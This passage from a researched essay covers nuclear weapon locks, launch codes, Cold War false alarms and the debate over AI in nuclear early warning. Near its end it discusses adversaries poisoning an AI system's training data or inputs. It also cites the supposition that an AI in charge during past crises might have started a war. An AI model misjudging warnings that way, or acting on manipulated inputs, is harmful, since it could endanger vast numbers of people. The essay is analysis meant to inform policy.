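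The limit on attempts makes it harder to ensure "always", the requirement that a weapon work whenever its use is ordered. A trained crew is unlikely to mistype a code ten times, but it might well enter a wrong code ten times if headquarters had sent it. The same wrong code could disable every weapon in a unit. Being able to check or change a code without opening the weapon reduces this risk, as do training codes, which let a crew practise without unlocking anything.

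An intruder can also try to bypass the lock without the code. Designers therefore put the lock deep inside the weapon, and from the early 1960s the Livermore laboratory worked on weapons that would become unusable if anyone tampered with them. One designer said that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) concludes that early locks could be bypassed with difficulty and that the F type apparently cannot be. Nobody outside the programme can test that conclusion. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, says he hopes the locks work as advertised.

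### What Bellovin could only infer

Bellovin's account of how a PAL works internally is informed guesswork, as he says himself. He thinks the lock most likely interrupts the electrical path to the detonators, and that early models probably used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines. A 1961 memorandum on Agnew's prototype gives the first idea some support, since it describes a coded receiver that interrupts arming circuits. The rotors are a guess based on the technology of the time. He also considered whether a modern lock might encrypt information the weapon needs to fire, but found no published evidence for it.

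A more surprising claim links the locks to public-key cryptography, which now secures online payments and lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. At a meeting in honour of Gus Simmons, a mathematician retiring from Sandia, a former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that the agency had invented the method in the 1960s on the basis of Kennedy's memorandum. Simmons agreed. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then requested the memorandum from the Kennedy Library and received a mostly intact copy, which contained nothing resembling public-key cryptography.

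Bellovin suspects that the agency invented the digital signature, a related technique that lets a recipient check who sent a message. A crew that receives an order to unlock a weapon needs to know that the order is genuine. But PAL codes of six or twelve digits are far too short for any known public-key system, and the only public-key PAL on record is a prototype from the late 1980s that never entered service. The recollections of two insiders deserve some weight, but no released document supports them.

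### Locks, safety signals and launch codes

Nuclear weapons and their launchers use several kinds of coded signal, and popular accounts often call all of them launch codes.

| Control | Where it is | What it guards against | Is the code secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique signal to a strong link | In the weapon | Fire, impact or stray current | Usually not |
| Permissive action link | In the weapon | Someone who has the weapon but no permission | Yes |
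| Launch-enable code or coded switch | In the launch equipment, missile or aircraft | A crew that tries to launch or release without an order | Yes |

The B-1 bomber shows the difference between a PAL and a coded switch. When B-1s were on nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off because the designers had left out the cockpit controls for them, apparently to save money. In flight, only a coded switch prevented the crew from releasing the bombs before they received a code from outside. The switch would not have protected a bomb that somebody had removed from the aircraft.

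The Pershing II, an American missile based in West Germany in the 1980s, needed a similar control for a different reason. Its computerised launch exercises ran a countdown that stopped one second before take-off. Stevens, the Sandia safety official, formally dissented from the Army's plan because he thought somebody could turn an exercise into a real launch. According to the National Security Archive's account of Stevens's history, Army captain John Wagner solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that required a coded signal.

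The codes on the card a president carries confirm the president's identity to the military. They do not unlock any weapon. Jimmy Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's in his clothes, and the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after the attempt on his life in 1981. Both incidents were embarrassing, but nobody could have armed a bomb with either card.

### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, told the best-known story about nuclear codes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). Robert McNamara had assured him that, as defense secretary, he had personally made sure the missiles had PALs. Blair replied that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to 00000000 and that every crew knew it. McNamara said, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

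Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether this was true. The answer was that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which cites Foreign Policy.

Blair (2015) replied with documents, including the June 1973 revision of a Minuteman manual. It described a panel in the launch centre with eight small wheels for entering digits, which the crew would leave at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A crew member turned a switch to unlock the missiles, and the two officers then turned their keys. By March 1978 the manual required crews to insert an unlock code. According to the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, the command had to take away the launch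 centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it.

These documents show that Blair was right on the most important point, that before 1977 a crew needed no code from outside to launch. Two officers still had to act together, and a second launch centre normally had to take part, but those safeguards depended on people. The lack of a code would not have stopped a crew that received a forged order, or a group that captured the centres and knew the procedure.

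The denial may still be literally accurate. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that signalled the missiles, and the 1977 history mentions an enable code stored in the launch centre. The panel might therefore have sent the missiles some other number when its wheels were set to zero. Blair maintained that the missiles needed the zeros. If the panel did send another number, eight zeros never enabled a missile, but the crew could still get everything it needed by turning a switch, which was what concerned the committee.

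Blair's description of the panel as one of the PALs that Kennedy and McNamara had ordered is less well supported. Bellovin objected in 2004 that a PAL is part of the warhead, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled the launch. Kennedy's order also covered only weapons for NATO. The Department of Defense memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off any decision on locks for Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready. McNamara may have misremembered a plan as an order, or given a later order that is not public. The evidence does not show that the Strategic Air Command disabled a PAL in defiance of the president.

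Blair's own experience also covers only part of the period. He served from 1972 to 1974, in a centre that controlled ten missiles and could take over forty more, according to the National Park Service. For the earlier years, from 1962, he relied on other crew members and on the absence of unlock codes from earlier manuals. This evidence is reasonable but less direct.

Blair's two accounts also explain the 1977 change differently. In 2004 he connected it with his campaign to protect the silos from terrorists, and Bellovin credited a 1977 article that Blair had co-written. In Blair's 2015 account, the Air Force wanted to save money by having fewer crew members. They would be on alert duty more often, and the Air Force decided to let them nap during their shifts. According to the 1977 history, the new equipment was meant to "prevent unauthorized launch" while one of the two officers slept.

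### The second officer and the screening of crews

Sandia's October 1961 safety report had recommended a two-person rule and coded controls. Stevens, who finished the report, also noticed that the manuals and training were so thorough that they could teach a disloyal technician how to defeat the weapon's protections. He wanted fewer copies of the manuals, with less unnecessary detail.

The rule relies on the second person being awake, competent and willing to intervene. Blair wrote that Minuteman crews had been sleeping on duty "all along", well before the Air Force permitted it, and that commanders ignored this. The new code of 1977 thus substituted for a human check that had often been missing. It worked even when no one was vigilant, but it covered only launches, whereas an officer who was awake could also notice a colleague's breakdown or stop him tampering with equipment.

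The armed forces also screen people before letting them near the weapons and keep checking them afterwards. They look at medical and psychological history, drug and alcohol use and general reliability, and supervisors can suspend someone who seems unfit. In 2014 an Air Force investigation into drug use implicated eleven officers in missile units. It also uncovered cheating in the monthly certification exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92 missile officers, according to *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. Investigators did not find that anyone had tried to misuse a weapon. The cheating is still a bad sign for the two-person rule, because officers who help one another hide mistakes are less likely to report one another.

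Blair cited a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, about 300 a year. They range from faulty handling equipment to deliberate breaches of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone came close to unauthorised use. But it does show that rules and screening have to work in an organisation where small failures are routine.

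### What a lock leaves uncovered

A PAL offers no protection when a false alarm persuades a president to retaliate, because the unlock codes go out with the order. Blair (2018) compared a president in that position to "a conductor on a runaway train", because the launch procedure pressures the president to decide quickly.

A lock also does not restrain anyone who already has the code. Inside the Strategic Air Command, the main concern was sometimes its own commander, General Thomas Power. One of his subordinates later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable" and had the means to launch the force. A coded lock guards against such a commander only if somebody else keeps the code. But if the codes are kept in too few places, an enemy can destroy them all, and predelegation requires some commanders to have them. According to Bellovin, the military distributes PAL codes fairly widely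 in encrypted form, including to air bases.

The protection also weakens once a war has begun. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president first gives an order. After a limited strike, the government would most need the locks to help keep the war from growing, but some crews may already have unlocked weapons.

Some weapons have had no such lock. The US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles on the grounds that nobody was likely to capture a submarine, no foreign crew handled the weapons, and messages to a submerged boat were slow and unreliable. One system for reaching deep submarines carried about one bit a minute. A crew acting together could launch the missiles, but a captain could not do so alone, because launching required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

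By 1997 the Navy had added a control that depends on a code from outside the submarine. A key needed for launch is kept in a safe aboard, and the crew receives the combination with the launch order. This resembles the Minuteman code more than a PAL, since it guards the launch and not the warhead. British submarine crews can launch without any outside code, so control still depends on their discipline. A lock would protect against a disloyal or mistaken crew, but it could also stop a loyal crew from launching after an attack on the home country. The American change suggests that this risk had become manageable, at least for a navy with many ways of sending messages to its submarines.

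### Offers of the technology to other states

A Soviet weapon fired without orders could have started the same war as an American one, so the United States had an interest in Soviet locks as well as its own. In 1971 it offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union, which declined, saying that it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Bellovin describes a Soviet arrangement that divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. A retired Soviet general later implied that his country did have technical controls at some point, so Soviet weapons may have had locks despite the refusal.

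The Soviet arrangement made some sense because the three groups reported to different superiors, which made them more independent of one another than two officers from the same unit. But people can be overpowered or persuaded, and the weapons would have had no other protection. France faced that danger in 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle while a nuclear device was at the Saharan test site. Bellovin says the device was then detonated in a test to keep the rebels from taking it, though the test may also have been part of the planned series.

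China asked for the technology in the 1990s. Bellovin leaves open whether the United States offered it to France, Israel, India or Pakistan. Sharing a lock may reveal something about the supplier's own weapons, and if the details leaked, they would be most useful to a group trying to use a stolen bomb. The recipient has to be sure that the supplier has not kept a way to disable the weapons in a war. A state can avoid some of these problems by building its own lock on the same principle, but it then has to find the design's weaknesses without help from anyone who has already made the same mistakes.

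## False warnings, and whether AI should help judge them

Coded locks do not protect against a president who orders retaliation because of a false warning. The risk of such an order depends partly on how long a government can wait. Launch on warning means retaliating before any enemy warhead has landed. It appeals most to states with missiles in fixed silos, because the enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy the missiles before they are launched. But it requires leaders to decide before anyone has physical proof of an attack.

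### Launch on warning, minute by minute

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), infrared satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight, while the northern radars of the early 1960s gave about 15. The satellites may therefore be the only source of evidence for roughly the first half of the flight.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, reports that in the late Cold War about 90% of America's Minuteman missiles could leave their silos within three minutes of an authenticated order. If sending and checking the order, and letting the missiles get clear, takes another five minutes, a president who waits for radar reports has about seven minutes to decide (30 − 15 − 3 − 5). Missiles from submarines near the coast leave almost no time, because the 1960s system for detecting them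 gave three to seven minutes' warning and the launch would take three of those.

Critics say that American and Russian missiles are on a "hair trigger", and officials deny it. Ford, a former American diplomat for nonproliferation, argues that critics and officials are both partly right, because the two countries can launch on warning but have not committed to doing so. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that Washington deliberately leaves adversaries unsure whether it would launch on confirmed warning, after the first detonations or only after the whole attack had landed. Missile submarines make it possible to wait, since they would survive an attack on the silos. Bruce Blair still thought the option to launch on warning was dangerous, because once planners wrote it into the war plans in the late 1970s, it weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

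### The 1979 test data and the 1980 chip

At that time American officers handled possible attacks through three levels of emergency telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives the number of times officers used each level.

| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
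| Missile display | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 routine, and 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None |

Duty officers had to judge a possible threat to North America almost twice a week. Nearly all these cases ended at the first level.

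On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and most accounts still say so. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. General Hartinger, who later commanded NORAD, wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

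Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The command posts received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's processed version, and within a minute officers noticed that the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while radars that were working normally had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

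Accounts differ on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter in a memo that it had not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes of a "full alert". Brown's memo is the only one of the three accounts written at the time, but he was also defending his own department.

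Historians have questioned the best-known anecdote about this alarm. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. In Gates's account, a third call cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned Carter. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a call that Odom himself received at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about a missile supposedly fired from a submarine off Oregon. He said that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Gates may have combined memories of more than one alarm.

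The next serious fault was in a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. At 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although NORAD had no sign of a launch when his staff telephoned.

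Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and officers at different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The procedure for such a conference included getting the Pacific Command's airborne command post ready to fly. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

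Three days later engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again on the live network. The bomber crews started their engines a second time. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The evidence supports them, because the officers had direct sensor data to compare with NORAD's messages and used it quickly. But the senators also asked whether the officers would have recognised a real attack amid the stray data. Nobody could be sure, so the failure had weakened confidence both that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed and that they would never be used by mistake.

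The chip was also only part of the cause. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts, and it used a warning of nuclear attack as its test message. It corrected both after June. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, Congress's auditors at the GAO blamed poor management and unsuitable computers, and GAO (1985) added lax test procedures. The government bought NORAD's computers under the same rules as its payroll machines, and the system that entered service in 1979 dated from a 1968 plan. Scott Sagan has criticised defence officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of the system's design. But after the alarms of May and June 1980, Brown privately told Carter he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive.

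### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

Soviet satellites produced a false alarm in September 1983. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes how Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite warning centre, saw signs that five American missiles were perhaps 20 minutes from their targets. The sensors had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

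Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed the American error of 1979, because a programmer had designed the simulated attack to look like a full-scale one. Officers caught that error by comparing the display with the direct data. The same method would not have helped Petrov much at first, because even real missiles would still have been below the horizon of the Soviet radars. A warning system therefore needs several kinds of check.

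In January 1995 the Russian warning system picked up a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled a submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly opened the briefcase he would have used to order a launch, before it became clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia. None of the American alarms is known to have reached the head of state, although relations between the two countries were much better in 1995 than in 1979. The sensors had worked, since the radar had tracked a real rocket, but the people interpreting its signals did not know that it was a research flight.

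### Able Archer 83

Precautions taken during a false alarm can look like preparations for an attack. Five days after the alarm of November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, which could then alarm the Americans further. An official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

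Something like this may have begun in November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already bad. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. According to Brookings, NATO crews loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft as part of the exercise. Soviet intelligence could not tell they were dummies, and Soviet forces prepared real ones. Leonard Perroots, a U.S. Air Force general, recommended against arming American aircraft in response.

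Perroots later wrote that the exercise could have led to "a potentially disastrous situation". The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department removed 15 pages on the war scare from a published official history without explanation. The removal followed a 2024 court ruling that the CIA could withhold Perroots's account. In November 2025 the Archive republished the missing documents, which it says show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a first strike.

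Other experts doubt that war was close. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers disagreed, saying that relations might have been on a "hair trigger". More recently, the historian Simon Miles, who has worked in Soviet-bloc archives, has argued that Moscow knew it was watching an exercise and did not expect an attack.

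The evidence about Soviet preparations is stronger than the evidence about what Soviet leaders believed. Leaders who feared an attack would have ordered real warheads onto aircraft, but cautious commanders who thought an attack unlikely might have done the same. The republished documents make it harder to dismiss the whole scare as a myth, but they don't show that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a launch.

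### What an alarm is worth on a quiet day and in a crisis

How much an alarm proves depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm per thousand days. (All the numbers here are invented.) On a quiet day, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000. In a million such days there would be ten attacks, and the system would detect about 9.9 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm means an attack is therefore

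9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100. In a million such days there would be 10,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 9,900, and about 990 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is now

9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 990) ≈ 91%.

The equipment and the signal on the screen are the same in both cases. Adding a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, changes the result considerably.

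| Evidence | Chance of a real attack on a quiet day | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% | 91% |
| One reports an attack, the other detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Both report an attack | 91% | 99.99% |

This is why American procedures call for two kinds of sensor. In a crisis, however, there is still a 9% chance of attack even when one sensor contradicts the other's alarm, and a president might find that hard to ignore. During the first part of a missile's flight, the radar detecting nothing is not evidence against an attack, because the missile has not yet come within its view.

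The crisis figures may also be too high, because they assume that false alarms are no more common than usual. In a crisis both sides move forces and hold exercises, and operators are more nervous. If false alarms happened once every hundred days, a single alarm would have only a 50% chance of signaling a real attack.

Leaders can also misjudge how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a president believes the chance was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000, he will think the alarm is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is about 9%. If Soviet leaders did overestimate the danger of an American attack in 1983, they were making this mistake when Petrov's alarm sounded.

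### The case for using AI

In principle, AI could help with several of these problems. Hays suggests that well-designed systems could reduce false alarms by combining data from many sensors and separating missiles from decoys and natural phenomena. If officials were more certain earlier in a missile's flight, they would have more time to talk, and more of them could take part. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is generally wary of AI in this field but lists better early warning among its possible benefits. Brookings suggests that AI could check human judgement, for instance when a frightened leader has overestimated the danger.

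In the example above, suppose AI made false alarms ten times rarer without missing any more attacks. A single alarm would then be correct 99% of the time in a crisis, but still false about 91% of the time on a quiet day. Officials would have far fewer alarms to misjudge, which would be a real improvement, but they would still have to treat each one with suspicion.

Warning is only one possible use of AI. A roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorted the uses into eight groups, from research and maintenance to planning, advice for the president and the direction of forces. Participants thought the risk varied greatly between groups. A wrong prediction about when a radio will need repair can do little harm, and a technician has time to check it, but nobody would have that time to check a program's advice to the president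 during an attack.

### Simulated wars, trusting operators and false data

One objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to train a warning system on missile tests, exercises and imaginary scenarios, which reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. In the 1979 false alarm, the attack on the screens was the kind of scenario such a system might learn from, so a program trained to recognise such scenarios might have been very confident that the attack was real.

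A second objection is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure and stress. Improving the AI could even increase the bias. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were used to dismissing false indications because they did so almost every week. If AI filtered out nearly all of them, operators would seldom see the system fail and would have little practice in doubting it when it did.

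An enemy could also manipulate the inputs. Hays warns that adversaries might tamper with a system's training data or with the data it receives from allies. Shanahan adds that faked recordings of political and military leaders could make an attack seem more likely before any sensor reported one. In the base-rate example, such a recording would raise the estimated chance of attack from the quiet-day figure towards the crisis figure.

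If a single AI system interprets all the data, the sensors' errors may also no longer be independent. Suppose the same program processes both signals, and one time in ten, an error that creates a false attack in one also creates it in the other. On a quiet day, agreement between the two would then mean a real attack about 9% of the time instead of 91%, even though the physical sensors were as different as before.

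Finally, AI may speed up decisions that benefit from delay. One panelist at the roundtable argued that the slowness of diplomacy and other human communication can calm a crisis, while military planners usually present speed as the advantage of AI. Faster analysis gives a president more time only if officials use the minutes it saves to check the warning rather than plan on an earlier launch.

Brookings goes further and suggests that an AI in charge during the Cuban crisis, Petrov's alarm or Able Archer might have started a war, because the doctrine of the time would have recommended it. This is speculation, as Brookings partly admits. Petrov's own argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, is simple enough to write into a program. The stronger point is that he rejected his instruments' warning for a reason his instructions did not cover, and developers cannot list all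 such reasons in advance.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person, not a machine, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But a person was in the loop in every false alarm described here. People prevented a worse outcome when they had independent information, a little time and the freedom to doubt what their screens showed. A rule that only requires a person to give the order does not guarantee any of these conditions.

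Shanahan is especially concerned about AI's indirect influence. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might shape an assessment that reaches the president in a crisis. The president would still make the decision, but without knowing that AI had affected the evidence. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any such use in assessments that support nuclear planning.

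Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Participants in the February 2026 roundtable said AI was already part of some components of these command systems. They may have been using a broader definition, since a nuclear command system has no clear boundary and outsiders can inspect very little of it.

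### Promises, a statute and a proposed ceiling

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Biden-Xi statement was the first of its kind between the United States and China, but it is not binding, and neither side can verify the other's software. It also covers only the final decision, so either country could comply while using AI to interpret every warning.

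American law goes slightly further. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states, as policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its list of what to protect, quoted by Hays, includes the checking of messages from command authorities and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision. This covers the path from the president to the weapon more clearly than the path from the sensor to the president, where the false alarms arose. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, promised more broadly to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

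Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that such promises create a false sense of security. They propose that states agree on a numerical ceiling for the risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and that each state decide how to meet it. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. By 1986 American regulators had set a goal of less than one large accidental release of radioactivity per million years of reactor operation.

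To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with an error and follows each chance to catch it. Suppose that an AI system invents an attack once in ten years. Automatic checks miss one such error in 100, operators miss one in 100 of those that reach them, and leaders launch on one in 100 of the rest. The annual risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million,

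which just reaches the ceiling. But if the operators trust the automatic checks so much that they miss half of the errors that get through, the risk is fifty times higher. The method at least makes automation bias visible, which a promise to keep a human in the loop does not.

The proposal's weakness is that nobody could confirm the result, as with the one-in-a-million limit for warheads. Sandia's engineers could at least test the parts by burning and crushing them, but this figure would depend entirely on estimates of how people and software behave in a crisis that has never happened. Saltini and Pan accept that states might find the risk impossible to quantify, but reply that this would be worth knowing because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate. That seems right, but it makes a stronger case for using event trees to compare designs and find weak points than for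 a treaty that sets a numerical limit.

By September 2026 the nuclear states had not agreed on what human control means in practice. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are racing to bring AI into their military and nuclear command systems without agreed definitions or any way to hold one another accountable. He hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would open talks on the subject at their summit that month. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that on 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It is not clear whether the dialogue will cover nuclear command.

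Kimball also wants the nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would reduce the danger from false warnings with or without AI. Some campaigners would do this by "de-alerting" the missiles, adding steps so that a launch takes hours or days. Ford doubts that governments will accept this for weapons they intend to keep. He would leave the missiles ready but make it safer to wait, using missile defences and making command posts and communications more likely to survive an attack. Perimeter could also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait, if they trusted it.

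## Normal accidents theory and the nuclear record

In June 1980 a faulty chip set off a false alarm, but only because of how the rest of the warning system used it. The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents of this kind "normal accidents" in his 1984 book of that title. He argued that they come from the structure of certain systems, so better parts and more careful people cannot eliminate them. Other researchers replied that well-run organisations can avoid them, and Scott Sagan used the American nuclear forces to test the two views.

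### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, traces the damage to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. A colleague who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was wrong in time to save the rest of the core.

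Normal accidents theory assumes that every part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and the people who run it. Designers therefore add alarms, backups and buffers, which handle most single failures.

Perrow's next premise is that in some systems, which he calls interactively complex, two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw. The parts of these systems sit close together, share supplies and feed back on one another, and operators have to infer from indirect readings what is happening inside. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle does not interact with one near the end. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, while the 250 components that Cortino and Murphy count in the American nuclear command system form more than 31,000 (250 × 249 ÷ 2). The parts in most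 of those pairs never affect each other, but nobody can test every pair to find out which do.

Complexity alone need not cause disaster. A university is complex, but a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class, and a dean can reverse a bad decision later. A normal accident also requires tight coupling, meaning that steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so it can still collapse, but from the failure of a part that engineers could have understood beforehand.

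Perrow concludes that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however hard everyone tries to prevent it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. His chart of industries puts nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in the same corner as nuclear power plants. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". That excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on bad management.

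Complexity and tight coupling also require opposite forms of authority. The people on the spot may be the only ones who can make sense of a strange combination of faults in a complex system, so they need freedom to act. But events in a tightly coupled system move too fast for local discussion, and only those at the top can see the whole, so decisions have to come from the centre. Perrow saw no way to have both without an expensive redesign. The problem is acute in nuclear forces, because an officer at a warning centre must be free to disbelieve his screen, while a missile crew must carry out a central order exactly and within minutes. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow thought society should abandon the system, shrink it, or rebuild it with simpler and looser connections.

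### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers were more impressed by how rarely some dangerous organisations failed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation still in business would pass this test.

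In a passage quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, Sagan says the theory's central belief is that good organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties", so it does not assume that people are perfectly rational. Organisations do this mainly through four practices. First, leaders make safety a priority and everyone agrees on it. Second, the organisation duplicates equipment and people. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people share control over the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Third, authority passes to whoever is closest to the problem, and a strong common culture leads these people to respond in the same way. Fourth, the organisation learns from accidents, near misses and simulations.

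Shared training and standards could solve Perrow's problem of authority by leading people to decide locally much as the centre would have. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini pointed out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can call off a landing.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this sailor may only act to bring about a safe state. The two-person rule likewise lets either officer block a launch. But a wrongly cancelled landing wastes a few minutes and some fuel, whereas an officer who wrongly blocks retaliation defeats the purpose of the force. Because of the always/never dilemma, a nuclear crew has no option that is safe in every case.

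### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan turned the two theories into predictions he could check against the records of the Strategic Air Command and the warning system.

| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Safety comes first, and the organisation agrees on this | Safety competes with readiness, budgets and the interests of each unit |
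| Redundancy | Overlapping parts make the whole more reliable than any one of them | Backups add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| Authority | A shared culture lets people on the spot act quickly and well | No arrangement provides both the central control and the local freedom required |
| Learning | Mishaps and exercises lead to lasting improvement | Blame, secrecy and self-interest distort the lessons |

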